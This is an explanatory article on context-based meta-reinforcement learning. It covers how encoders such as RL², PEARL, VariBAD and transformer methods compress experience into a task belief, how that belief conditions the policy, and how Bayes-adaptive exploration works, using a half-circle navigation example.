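# Context-based meta-reinforcement learning and the cost of training on many tasks

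## What is meta-reinforcement learning, and what does it trade away?

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is a family of machine-learning methods that train a program on many related problems so that it can learn a new one quickly. Plain reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, is slow. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, note that the best systems of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes to master one Atari video game, or close to 40 days of nonstop play, while a human player needed two hours. They attribute the gap largely to prior knowledge, which the human already has and the program starts without. Meta-RL tries to supply that knowledge by training the program on related problems beforehand.

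Context-based methods, one branch of meta-RL, leave the agent's neural network unchanged after training. On a new problem, the agent summarises what has happened so far and uses the summary to choose what to do next.

### One task

A task, in this field, is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode starts afresh from a starting state and runs for up to $T$ steps, and its return is the sum of its rewards,

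$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $\tau$ is the record of the episode, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one MDP.

A small navigation problem illustrates most of what follows. A point robot starts at the centre of a half-circle of radius 1 and cannot see the goal, which lies somewhere on the arc. The state is the robot's position, and an action is a short move. The robot earns a reward of 1 on each step it spends within 0.2 of the goal, and 0 otherwise. Each goal position is a separate task, so the goal's angle determines the MDP. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) and *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) both use this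 problem to explain their methods, and it is a common benchmark, for example in *MAMBA* (2024).

An ordinary agent trained on a single goal learns to walk straight to it. If the goal moves, the policy is nearly useless. A reward radius of 0.2 covers about 0.4 of the arc of possible goals, which is 3.14 long, so walking to any fixed point earns reward for roughly one goal in eight. The agent would have to train again, which may take hundreds of thousands of steps on a problem of this kind, according to *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023). A meta-trained agent should need only a handful of episodes.

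### Many tasks

Meta-RL starts from a task distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$, which produces both the training and test tasks. In the example, it is uniform over the arc. The tasks usually share states and actions but differ in rewards, dynamics or where an episode starts.

Learning then happens at two speeds. The inner loop is what the agent does with one task: it takes the data $\mathcal{D}$ gathered there and turns them into a policy. Beck and colleagues write it as a function $f_\theta$, whose parameters $\theta$ stay put while the agent works on that task. The outer loop changes $\theta$, slowly and over many tasks, so that the inner loop produces better policies. The usual names are adaptation for the inner loop and meta-training for the outer one. The agent's whole encounter with one task is a trial, and a trial may span several episodes. Beck and colleagues define the quantity that meta-training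 maximises. With the episodes of a trial numbered from 0, it is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D} \mid f_\theta, \mathcal{M}} \Big[ \sum_{k=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_k) \Big].$$

In this formula, $G(\tau_k)$ is the return of episode $k$. The sum adds the returns from episode $K$ to the end of the trial, which has $H$ episodes. The inner expectation averages over the data the agent might collect when it runs the inner loop $f_\theta$ on a task $\mathcal{M}$, and the outer expectation averages over tasks drawn from the distribution.

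$K$ is the number of free exploration episodes, whose returns do not count. Suppose each trial on the half-circle has two episodes. With $K=0$ both count, so an agent that finds the goal halfway through the first episode should stay there and collect reward. With $K=1$ only the second counts, so the agent has no reason to stay at the goal during the first, as long as it remembers the location. The choice of $K$ matters more where mistakes are harmful, because an agent has no reason to avoid accidents during a free episode.

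### The task as a hidden part of the state

The half-circle agent starts from the same point in each episode, but it moves along the arc in one episode and straight to the goal in the next. This looks odd for an MDP, where the best action depends only on the current state. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, explain it by treating the task as part of the state, a part that stays fixed during a trial and is the only one the agent cannot observe. A decision problem with unobserved state is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Here the full state is the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s_t)$, and the agent observes only $s_t$, its own last action and the reward that followed.

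The agent has to observe that reward, because nothing else on the half-circle distinguishes one goal from another. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues tested this in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates. When they removed only the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance.

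In a POMDP the best policy depends on the whole history of observations, or on a summary that keeps everything relevant in that history. For a hidden task the belief is such a summary: the agent's probability distribution over which task it faces. It starts as the task distribution, $b_0 = p(\mathcal{M})$, and Bayes' rule updates it after every step:

$$b_{t+1}(\mathcal{M}) \propto P(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \mathcal{M})\; b_t(\mathcal{M}).$$

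On the half-circle, the belief starts out uniform over the possible goals. Each unrewarded step along the arc rules out the goals within 0.2 of the robot and shifts their probability to the part of the arc it has not yet searched. The first reward rules out every goal more than 0.2 away. Humplik and colleagues also show that the belief depends only on the transitions the agent has seen, not on the policy that produced them, which matters for learning from old data.

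The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return when the agent starts without knowing its task. On the half-circle, it searches along the arc in the first episode and goes directly to the goal in the second. Its return is lower than that of a policy given the goal from the start, because searching takes time. Dorfman and colleagues worked from the training logs of single-goal agents, each of which had ended up walking quickly to its own goal. The meta-agent had to learn to search, which none of those agents ended up doing, so copying them would not have been enough.

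Exact beliefs can be computed only in the simplest problems. Practical methods therefore either train a network to approximate the belief or feed the history to a network with memory, which learns during meta-training what to keep.

### Adapting by context and adapting by gradient

An agent can also adapt by changing its weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets. The best-known method of this kind is MAML, from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It learns starting weights $\phi_0$ from which ordinary learning goes fast. On a new task the agent plays some episodes with the starting policy, estimates from them how its return $\hat{J}$ would change with the weights, and takes a step uphill:

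$$\phi_1 = \phi_0 + \alpha \nabla_{\phi_0} \hat{J}(\phi_0),$$

with $\alpha$ the step size. The outer loop adjusts $\phi_0$ so that the return after this step is as high as possible across tasks. A context-based agent takes no such step. Its context is the set of transitions (state, action, reward, next state) collected so far in the task, a network compresses the context into a latent context $z$, and the policy $\pi_\theta(a|s,z)$ changes its behaviour because its input has changed.

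In the half-circle example, a context-based agent can react as soon as it receives a reward, even in the middle of an episode. MAML has to finish its episodes before it can compute a gradient, and if none of them reached the goal, every return is zero and so is the estimated gradient. Finn and colleagues tested navigation with a reward based on distance to the goal at every step, which avoids this problem. MAML's advantage is that its inner loop is a general-purpose learning algorithm, so under some conditions it can keep improving on tasks that the training distribution would never produce.

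*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the label "context-based" for methods that aggregate experience into a latent representation and condition the policy on it. Usage still varies. Beck and colleagues divide roughly the same methods into "black box" and "task inference". Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, classify Rakelly's method, PEARL, under gradient-based learning, even though its policy weights do not change on a new task. In-context reinforcement learning is a newer name for a largely overlapping set of methods.

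### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than these names. Wang and colleagues credit Schmidhuber and colleagues with what seems to be the first use of "meta-RL", in 1996 work that did not use neural networks. They take their definition of meta-learning from Thrun and Pratt (1998), who say an agent meta-learns if, on average, it improves faster on each new task than it did on earlier ones. In 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network, one whose internal activity carries over from step to step, on a series of related prediction problems, after which it could learn new ones with its weights frozen. But that network received the correct answer after every step, while a reinforcement learning agent receives only rewards.

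In 2016, two groups independently applied meta-learning to tasks with rewards. Duan and colleagues used a "slow" reinforcement-learning algorithm to train the weights of a recurrent network, and described the network's activations as carrying out a "fast" one. The activations carry over between episodes within a trial and reset when a new trial starts. On randomly generated MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, the trained network collected more reward over 10 episodes than the best hand-designed algorithm in the comparison (156.2 against 150.2). Over 100 episodes it collected less (1,913.7 against 1,973.9), and Duan's group suspected that long trials had made the slow algorithm's problem too hard.

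Wang and colleagues trained their network for 20,000 episodes on two-armed bandits, with new payout rates in each episode, and then froze the weights. On new bandits, it lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, which is Bayes-optimal for this problem. These results are averaged over the five best of 100 randomly chosen training settings, so a first attempt would probably do worse.

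### Two neighbours

Multi-task reinforcement learning also trains on many tasks, but it gives the agent a label that identifies the current one. On the half-circle, the label would be the goal's angle, so the agent wouldn't have to search for the goal. This usually makes the problem easier, and Finn and colleagues use an agent with that information as an upper bound. But Beck and colleagues point out that if the label is only an index number, a new task's number gives the agent no information about the task, while an agent that works from experience may still cope.

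Meta-RL also resembles pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Beck and colleagues imagine a robot chef that must learn the layout of each customer's kitchen. Its makers could pretrain it in one kitchen and fine-tune it in the customer's, but the pretraining would not be optimized for the fine-tuning. With meta-RL, they would train it in many kitchens and score it on how well it does during or after adaptation to each. The difference can be large. In some of Finn and colleagues' locomotion tests, a policy pretrained on all the tasks was a worse starting point than random weights. The distinction is less clear for large pretrained models. Hoppmann and Scholz describe the training of these models as ordinary transfer learning on a vast scale, but say the models later adapt to new tasks much as a meta-learner does.

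### The trade

Beck and colleagues write that meta-learning makes learning a new task more efficient, but makes training less efficient and the result less general. Training needs more data because it produces a whole learning algorithm rather than a single policy. The result is less general because that algorithm fits the tasks it was trained on. For example, a goal on the lower half of the circle has zero probability under the task distribution, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. An exactly Bayes-optimal agent would therefore search only the upper arc.

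Whether meta-training is worthwhile depends on how often the agent has to adapt. If meta-training takes $N$ more steps than ordinary training and saves $n$ steps on each new task, it breaks even after $N/n$ tasks. This calculation counts all steps equally, so it can overstate or understate the benefit of meta-training. A million steps in a simulator may be preferable to a thousand in a customer's kitchen, where a clumsy robot can break things.

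Meta-training requires both environment steps and distinct tasks, and the two quantities can vary independently. With 100 training goals on the half-circle, Rakelly and colleagues needed about a million steps, where an earlier method used about a hundred million. The effort needed to add a task also varies. A new half-circle task takes only one random number, but somebody has to build or model a new kitchen.

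Training for more steps cannot make up for missing tasks, either. Suppose meta-training uses only two goals, at 45 and 135 degrees. The best policy for that pair walks to one and, if it gets no reward, goes straight to the other. A goal at the top of the arc lies at least 0.29 from that path, outside the reward radius of 0.2, so the agent walks past it. More training on the same two goals would only reinforce this route.

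## How is experience turned into a context that steers the policy?

Anything a context-based agent learns on a new task has to reach the policy as an input. On the half-circle, the useful part of that input is just the goal's angle and the agent's uncertainty about it. The agent has to infer both from a growing list of transitions, most of them unrewarded and similar. An encoder has to compress this list, and some training signal has to train the encoder to keep the useful parts.

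### The pipeline

Every step of a trial goes round the same loop:

1. The newest transition, $c_n = (s, a, r, s')$, joins the context, which after $N$ steps is $c_{1:N}$.
2. The encoder, a network with weights $\phi$, maps the context to the latent context $z$. Some encoders output a single vector. Others output a distribution $q_\phi(z|c_{1:N})$, usually a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each component of $z$.
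3. The policy $\pi_\theta(a|s,z)$ chooses the next action.

If the robot found the goal at 70 degrees in its first episode, $z$ sends it straight there when it starts again from the centre.

Methods differ in how often they refresh $z$. RL², the recurrent method of Duan and colleagues, updates it after every step. PEARL draws one $z$ and holds it for a whole episode because of how it explores.

### Recurrent networks: the hidden state is the context

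RL² has no separate encoder. At each step its recurrent network receives the current state, the previous action and reward, and a flag $d$ that equals 1 if the last episode has just ended:

$$h_t = \mathrm{GRU}\big(h_{t-1},\; e(s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, d_{t-1})\big), \qquad \pi(a|h_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b).$$

Here $e$ turns the raw inputs into a vector, and the GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a standard recurrent cell whose gates control how much of the old hidden state $h_{t-1}$ to overwrite. A final layer turns $h_t$ into action probabilities. Without the flag, the robot's jump from the arc back to the centre would look like a very odd move. Since $h_t$ is not reset at the jump, it can carry the goal's position from one episode to the next. Duan and colleagues tried resetting part of $h_t$ at each new episode and saw no improvement.

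The hidden state has the same size after ten steps as after ten thousand, so acting takes the same amount of computation at every step. But each new transition partly overwrites the summary of the old ones, so information about an early reward has to survive every later update. Training is also awkward because gradients have to propagate back through all those steps. The network processes transitions in order, and if the order carries no information about the task, the network has to learn that from data.

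A memory of this kind can represent better strategies than reinforcement learning finds. On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected a total reward of 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture by supervised learning to copy the Gittins index's choices, and it matched the index on new bandits.

### Attention over the history

A transformer keeps the recent transitions themselves and looks back over them at each step. Melo (2022), in *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, built a meta-RL agent, TrMRL, on this idea. It first turns each time step (state, action, reward and end-of-episode flag) into a vector. From that vector it computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each by a learned linear map. The output at step $t$ is a weighted average of the values so far:

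$$\mu_t = \sum_{n=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,n}\, v_n, \qquad \alpha_{t,n} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and a past step gets a large weight if its key matches the current query. TrMRL stacks several such layers, and the last layer's output for the current step goes to the policy. The same mechanism works when the history is text, as in a language model.

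When the robot is back at the centre, attention can place nearly all its weight on the few rewarded transitions, however many unrewarded ones came afterwards. The information doesn't have to survive hundreds of overwrites, but it must still be inside the window. TrMRL stores a fixed number of steps and drops the oldest when the window is full, so a robot that searches for longer than the window covers loses track of which part of the arc it has already searched. A longer window helps, but attention then has to compare each new step with more stored steps.

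A single attention operation ignores the order of the stored steps. Transformers therefore add a positional encoding to each vector, a pattern that depends on the vector's place in the sequence. The network can then use order where it matters, but must learn to ignore it elsewhere.

Earlier attempts to train transformers by reinforcement learning had been unstable, and one reportedly performed no better than random. Melo avoided this problem in TrMRL with a special weight initialization scheme. In results averaged over three random seeds, TrMRL mostly equalled or beat RL², PEARL and MAML on simulated locomotion and robot-arm tasks. When a simulated runner had to match an unknown target speed, TrMRL needed only about 20 time steps to reach its best performance. It did worse than VariBAD, which maintains an explicit belief about the task, on a pushing task in which the same transitions fit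 many different goals.

The averaging in attention may be relevant to that failure. Attention weights sum to 1, so a hundred copies of the same transition give the same average as one copy. The average therefore does not reflect the amount of evidence, although a transformer can learn to track it, for instance with the help of positional encodings.

### One Gaussian factor per transition

PEARL's encoder ignores order altogether. The justification comes from Bayes' rule. Applying the update from the previous section $N$ times gives

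$$b_N(\mathcal{M}) \propto p(\mathcal{M}) \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(s'_n, r_n \mid s_n, a_n, \mathcal{M}),$$

and a product is the same in any order. Each transition contains its own before and after, so shuffling the list destroys nothing that bears on the task. This relies on two conditions. The agent must observe the full state, since otherwise the chance of the next observation depends on earlier ones. The task must also stay put, because if the goal moved halfway through a trial, recent transitions would deserve more weight than old ones.

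Rakelly and colleagues copied the form of this product. One small network looks at each transition separately and outputs a Gaussian over $z$ with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\sigma_n^2$. The encoder multiplies them:

$$q_\phi(z|c_{1:N}) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_n, \sigma_n^2).$$

A product of Gaussians is again a Gaussian once rescaled. Its precision, meaning one over the variance, is the sum of the factors' precisions, and its mean is their precision-weighted average:

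$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_n \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_n \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

Take a single component of $z$ and three transitions:

| Transition | Factor mean | Factor variance | Factor precision | Mean so far | Variance so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.63 | 0.14 |

The final precision is $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$, so the variance is $1/7 \approx 0.14$. The mean is $(1 \times 1.0 + 2 \times 2.0 + 4 \times 1.6)/7 = 11.4/7 \approx 1.63$. The third transition has the smallest variance and gets four sevenths of the weight, while the first has the largest variance and gets one seventh. Processing the transitions in reverse order would give running means of 1.60, 1.73 and 1.63, so the final mean would be the same. The mean is a weighted average, much as in attention, but the output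 here also includes the total precision, which grows with every transition. On the half-circle, a trained encoder should give a rewarded step a narrow factor and an uninformative step near the centre a very wide one.

The Gaussian form has two drawbacks. First, the variance shrinks even when the evidence conflicts. For example, two factors with means of −5 and 5 and variances of 1 give a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, which is a fairly confident belief in a value that neither factor supports. Second, a Gaussian has only one peak. After a robot has searched the middle of the arc without success, its belief should cover two separate regions, one on each side. The components of $z$ need not correspond to the angle, so the network has some freedom to work around this, but the shape of the belief is still restricted.

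*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) objects that PEARL's product has no separate term for the prior, the belief before any evidence. Each factor therefore has to include a share of the prior, and the right share depends on the number of factors. Suppose the prior has precision 1 and each transition contributes 0.5. With one transition, the single factor should have precision 1.5. With 100 transitions, the total should be $1 + 100 \times 0.5 = 51$, or 0.51 per factor. But the network processes one transition at a time, so it cannot adjust each factor to the number of transitions. The mismatch is worst when the context is short, since the prior's share per factor shrinks as the context grows. Multiplying the prior in once, as an extra factor, would remove the mismatch.

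The practical benefit of ignoring order is less clear than the theory suggests. When Rakelly and colleagues replaced their encoder with a recurrent one on the target-speed task, performance was comparable, although training was slower. Performance fell steeply only when they also trained the policy on whole trajectories rather than shuffled transitions. You and Kurniawati cite this test as evidence that order-dependent encoders work badly with off-policy learning, but the result suggests that the drop came more from the policy's training batches than from the encoder.

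### What teaches the encoder

The encoder has no target value for $z$. RL² and TrMRL train it using only the return: if storing the goal's position leads to more reward, training strengthens the weights that store it. This requires nothing beyond the tasks themselves and never trains the network to store useless information. But the signal is indirect, because information observed now may affect the reward only an episode later, and training doesn't reinforce storing it until the policy has also learned to use it.

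PEARL gets a more direct signal from its critic, a network $Q(s,a,z)$ that estimates the return the agent will collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training makes this estimate agree with the reward just received plus the estimated value $\bar{V}$ of the next state. Leaving out the discount factor, the encoder's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{encoder}} = \underbrace{\big(Q(s,a,z) - (r + \bar{V}(s',\bar z))\big)^2}_{\text{critic error}} \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z|c)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

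averaged over transitions and over draws of $z$; the bars mean that no gradient flows through those terms. A move towards 70 degrees is worth a lot if the goal is there and little otherwise, so the critic can't be accurate unless $z$ indicates where the goal is. Rakelly and colleagues also tried training the encoder to maximise the policy's return, or to reconstruct states and rewards, and the critic's error worked best.

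The second term limits how much information $z$ carries about the context. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the encoder's output distribution is from a standard Gaussian that is the same for every task. For one component it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. If the encoder ignores the context and always outputs mean 0 and variance 1, the KL is zero and $z$ carries no information. In the worked example it is 0.50 after one transition, 1.60 after two and 1.87 after three, because the belief moves away from 0 and narrows. Averaged over contexts, the KL is an upper bound on the information that $z$ contains about the context. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this term in the loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, using the third transition adds about 0.03 to the loss, so it helps only if it lowers the critic's error by more than that. Encoding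 the goal's position reduces the error enough to outweigh the added penalty, but encoding the robot's exact route does not. An encoder that stored such details could come to recognise individual training tasks instead of learning what distinguishes tasks in general.

A different signal comes from prediction. In VariBAD, by Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, a recurrent encoder outputs a mean and variance for $z$ after every step. A second network, the decoder, then has to predict rewards and next states from $z$, given the states and actions. For each step $t$ of a trial, training maximises

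$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\phi(z|c_{1:t})}\Big[\sum_{i} \log p(s_{i+1}|s_i,a_i,z) + \log p(r_{i+1}|s_i,a_i,s_{i+1},z)\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z|c_{1:t})\,\|\,q_\phi(z|c_{1:t-1})\big).$$

The sum covers the whole trial, including the steps after $t$, which are available because training uses recorded trials. So even when the robot has searched only the right half of the arc, $z$ must support sensible predictions about rewards on the left. The KL term compares the belief with the previous step's belief rather than with a fixed Gaussian, which discourages changes that the new transition does not justify.

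The agent doesn't need the decoder at test time, but researchers can use it to see what $z$ contains. On a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal, Zintgraf and colleagues used it to predict the chance of reward in each cell. The predicted chance dropped to zero for cells the agent had visited, and the variance of $z$ fell close to zero once the agent found the goal. VariBAD's policy receives the mean and variance of $z$, so it can act differently when the belief is uncertain.

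PEARL and VariBAD also differ in which gradients reach the encoder. PEARL's encoder learns from the critic. In VariBAD, Zintgraf and colleagues usually block the gradient from the policy's objective, because letting it through made little difference, slowed training and could conflict with the prediction loss. The drawback is that the prediction loss trains the encoder to capture every regularity in the environment, including ones with no bearing on how to act.

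If the designers know what distinguishes the training tasks, they can train the encoder to predict the true task label. On the half-circle, the encoder would learn to output the goal's angle from the transitions. Unlike in multi-task learning, the agent needs the label only during meta-training. A label can contain too much, such as dozens of physical constants of which two matter, or too little. One remedy is to train a multi-task policy on the labels first and use the representation it develops as the encoder's target. *TIMRL* (Qi, Li and Huang, 2025) uses labels for kinds of task. A transformer classifies the context, and the predicted class selects one Gaussian from a set, which gives the belief more than one possible peak. The loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted class numbers, so it penalizes mistaking class 1 for class 3 four times as much as mistaking it for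 class 2, although the numbering is arbitrary.

Contrastive losses need only to know which transitions came from the same task. The encoder computes $z$ from one batch of a task's transitions and $z^+$ from another batch of the same task. Training then makes this pair more alike than pairs from different tasks:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\kappa)}{\sum_{j} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_j)/\kappa)},$$

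where $\mathrm{sim}$ is a measure of similarity, $\kappa$ a scaling constant, and the $z_j$ include $z^+$ and one latent from each of the other tasks. With four tasks, an encoder that can't tell them apart has a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and one that separates them perfectly approaches 0. There is nothing to reconstruct, which is convenient when states are images. However, the loss pushes two tasks apart even if they call for the same behaviour. The encoder can also cheat: if a different policy collected each task's data, it can tell the tasks apart by how the agent moved, without learning anything about the goals.

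### Does the signal matter as much as it seems?

Several of these methods were presented as improvements on plain recurrent networks. Removing VariBAD's decoder and its loss leaves essentially RL², which Zintgraf and colleagues found learned more slowly and less stably than the full method. Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, give reason to doubt that this is good evidence for prediction as a training signal. They compared training on return alone, on true task labels and on trajectory prediction, giving each the same tuning budget of five learning rates and three random seeds.

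Training on return alone performed best in most environments, provided the recurrent network passed its summary to the policy in the right way. It did better on three small grid-worlds, including one that Beck and colleagues had designed to be hard for return-only training, where the agent sees the goal only at the first step of each episode. It also did much better on two tasks where a simulated robot must run in an unknown direction. On a walking robot whose dynamics vary in 65 parameters, label-based training did slightly better, but those same methods were among the worst elsewhere.

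In a memory test in Minecraft, a red or green signal at the start determined which way to turn after 16 rooms. A right turn earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 3. The return-trained agent learned to adapt reliably within two episodes. The prediction-trained agent learned to get through the rooms but did not reliably remember the signal. On the grid-world, adding a label-based loss to the return objective lowered performance, whatever the weight of that loss.

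The comparison used only three seeds per method and did not include PEARL's critic signal or contrastive losses. Still, it suggests that some of the improvement credited to training signals comes from giving the policy direct access to the current state. In RL², the policy receives the current state only through the hidden state, mixed in with everything the network remembers. Methods with a separate encoder usually also pass the state to the policy directly. When Beck and colleagues gave the plain recurrent agent the current state a second time, its performance improved without any change to the training signal.

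### How $z$ enters the policy

The simplest way is concatenation: join $s$ and $z$ into one long vector and feed it to the policy network. Its first layer then computes

$$W_s s + W_z z + b.$$

For a fixed $z$, the term $W_z z$ is a constant, so the task can only shift this layer's output and can't change how the layer responds to the state. Suppose one task needs the action $a = s$ and another needs $a = -s$. A single linear layer with concatenated inputs can't do both, because $z$ would have to multiply $s$ rather than be added to it. Deeper networks can approximate the multiplication, but all tasks still share the same weights, and an improvement for one task may harm another.

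A hypernetwork avoids this by generating the policy's weights. It takes the summary of the history and outputs every weight and bias of a second network, which maps the state to an action. In the example, it would output a weight of 1 for one task and −1 for the other. The agent's learned weights are those of the hypernetwork, and they still don't change on a new task; only the policy weights it outputs do.

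With the layer sizes that Beck and colleagues used, two layers of the policy alone contain about 98,000 weights. The hypernetwork must generate all of them, so careless starting values can ruin training. They therefore start the hypernetwork's last layer with a zero weight matrix and a non-zero bias. At first, the hypernetwork produces the same reasonable policy whatever the history, and training introduces differences between tasks only as they become useful. With a common general-purpose initialisation, the hypernetwork did badly on the walking robot.

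On every environment in the comparison, the hypernetwork matched or beat the recurrent agent that receives the state twice. The two were about equal on two of the locomotion tasks, so direct access to the state accounts for most of the gain there. Generating the weights helped further on the others. Concatenation is still common, partly because it is simple and works with any policy network.

### Two encoders from 2025

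The method of You and Kurniawati, GLiBRL, replaces PEARL's approximate product with exact Bayesian updating. Neural networks turn each transition into a set of features, and the model assumes that rewards and next states are linear functions of these features, plus noise. The features are the same for every task, and only the linear coefficients differ. Inferring the task thus becomes a regression problem with a known solution. For rewards, let the rows of $C$ be the feature vectors of the transitions so far, $\mathbf{r}$ their rewards, $m$ the prior mean of the coefficients and $\Xi$ their prior precision, measured relative to the noise. Then

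$$\Xi' = \Xi + C^\top C, \qquad m' = \Xi'^{-1}\big(C^\top \mathbf{r} + \Xi\, m\big).$$

Suppose there is one feature, the prior has mean 0 and precision 1, and two transitions have feature values 1 and 2 and rewards 0.5 and 1.4. The new precision is $1 + 1^2 + 2^2 = 6$, and the new mean is $(1 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 1.4)/6 = 0.55$. As in PEARL, each transition adds evidence and the order doesn't matter. But the prior is counted only once, which removes the problem with context length. However, the inference is exact only under the linear model. If the learned features fit a new task badly, the belief will have high precision but the wrong mean.

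You and Kurniawati tested GLiBRL on Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pushing a block. Its ML10 version has 10 kinds of task for training and 5 others for testing, and ML45 has 45 for training and 5 others for testing. GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate of the methods compared on both, though MAML had a slightly better average rank across the individual ML10 tasks (2.25 against 2.50). On locomotion tasks, with the same learning algorithm and the same million training steps as PEARL, its return was up to 1.8 times PEARL's. GLiBRL's policy receives only the mean of the belief, because adding the covariances made training unstable. Unlike VariBAD's policy, it therefore has no direct measure of how uncertain the agent is.

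Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, leave actions out of the context, so their encoder, CRAFT, receives only states and rewards. They argue that a description of the task should not depend on the policy that collected the data, and that an encoder without actions could also learn from demonstrations that lack recorded actions. One part of a transformer processes the states, another processes the rewards, and a cross-attention layer combines them into a Gaussian over a five-dimensional $z$. The encoder learns through prediction and receives no gradient from the policy.

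Leaving actions out of the context loses no information about the task on the half-circle, because the robot's position when it earned a reward shows where the goal is. It would lose a lot of information if tasks differed in motor strength, because a strong motor given a weak command can produce the same movement as a weak motor given a strong one, and only the action distinguishes them. Soufi Enavati and colleagues explicitly assume that past states make up for the missing actions, and they consider this safe for Meta-World, where a controller carries out high-level movement commands.

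On ML10's training tasks, CRAFT succeeded in 69% of attempts, SDVT in 66% and VariBAD in 45%. SDVT extends VariBAD by breaking tasks into shared subtasks and also training on imagined combinations of them. On the five held-out tasks, SDVT led with 23.7%, followed by CRAFT with 19% and VariBAD with 10%. Soufi Enavati and colleagues attribute SDVT's lead to the imagined tasks, which expose the policy to a wider range of beliefs during training.

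## How does the agent explore before it knows which task it faces?

An encoder can only compress the transitions that the agent has collected. If the half-circle robot stands still at the centre, its transitions fit every goal equally well, and no encoder can infer the goal's angle from them. Random moves help little, since a random walk takes a long time to reach the arc. A better strategy is to go straight to the arc and search along it, but the agent must first learn where goals tend to be. Meta-training therefore has to teach the agent how to explore, as well as how to use what it finds.

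Beck and colleagues distinguish exploration within a task from meta-exploration, the search for good strategies during meta-training. A robot chef explores within a task when it opens every cabinet in a new kitchen. Meta-exploration is the earlier process of discovering that strategy, and it can fail even when the strategy is simple.

### Adding the belief to the state

The standard way to turn a problem with a hidden task back into an ordinary MDP is to add the belief to the state. The result is a Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP), whose state is the pair $(s_t, b_t)$ of ordinary state and belief. Its rewards and transitions are averages over the tasks that the agent might be facing:

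$$R^+(s_t,b_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim b_t}\big[R_{\mathcal{M}}(s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad P^+(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,b_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim b_t}\big[P_{\mathcal{M}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Bayes' rule then gives $b_{t+1}$ from the next state and reward the agent observes. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be at any of eight locations. Stepping onto one of them has an expected reward of 1/8. After the agent finds three of them empty, stepping onto one of the others has an expected reward of 1/5.

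The Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected return in the BAMDP. It gets no bonus for information, so a test is worthwhile only if the resulting belief leads to higher rewards later. Take a slot machine with two arms. The first always pays 0.6. The second pays 1 on every pull with probability 0.3, and otherwise never pays anything. Over $T$ pulls, staying with the first arm earns $0.6T$. Trying the second arm once, and keeping it only if it pays, earns on average

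$$0.3\,T + 0.7 \times 0.6\,(T-1) = 0.72\,T - 0.42 ,$$

which is more than $0.6T$ only if $T$ is above 3.5. With three pulls, the Bayes-optimal policy never finds out what the second arm pays. With four, it tries that arm immediately.

Computing the Bayes-optimal policy is rarely feasible, because a planner has to consider every belief the agent might hold. With eight goals that the robot can only rule out or confirm, there are 255 possible beliefs for each position of the robot. With 30 goals there are more than a billion, and with a continuous range of goals there are infinitely many. VariBAD avoids this planning by using ordinary reinforcement learning to train a policy that takes an approximate belief as input.

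### Testing one guess per episode

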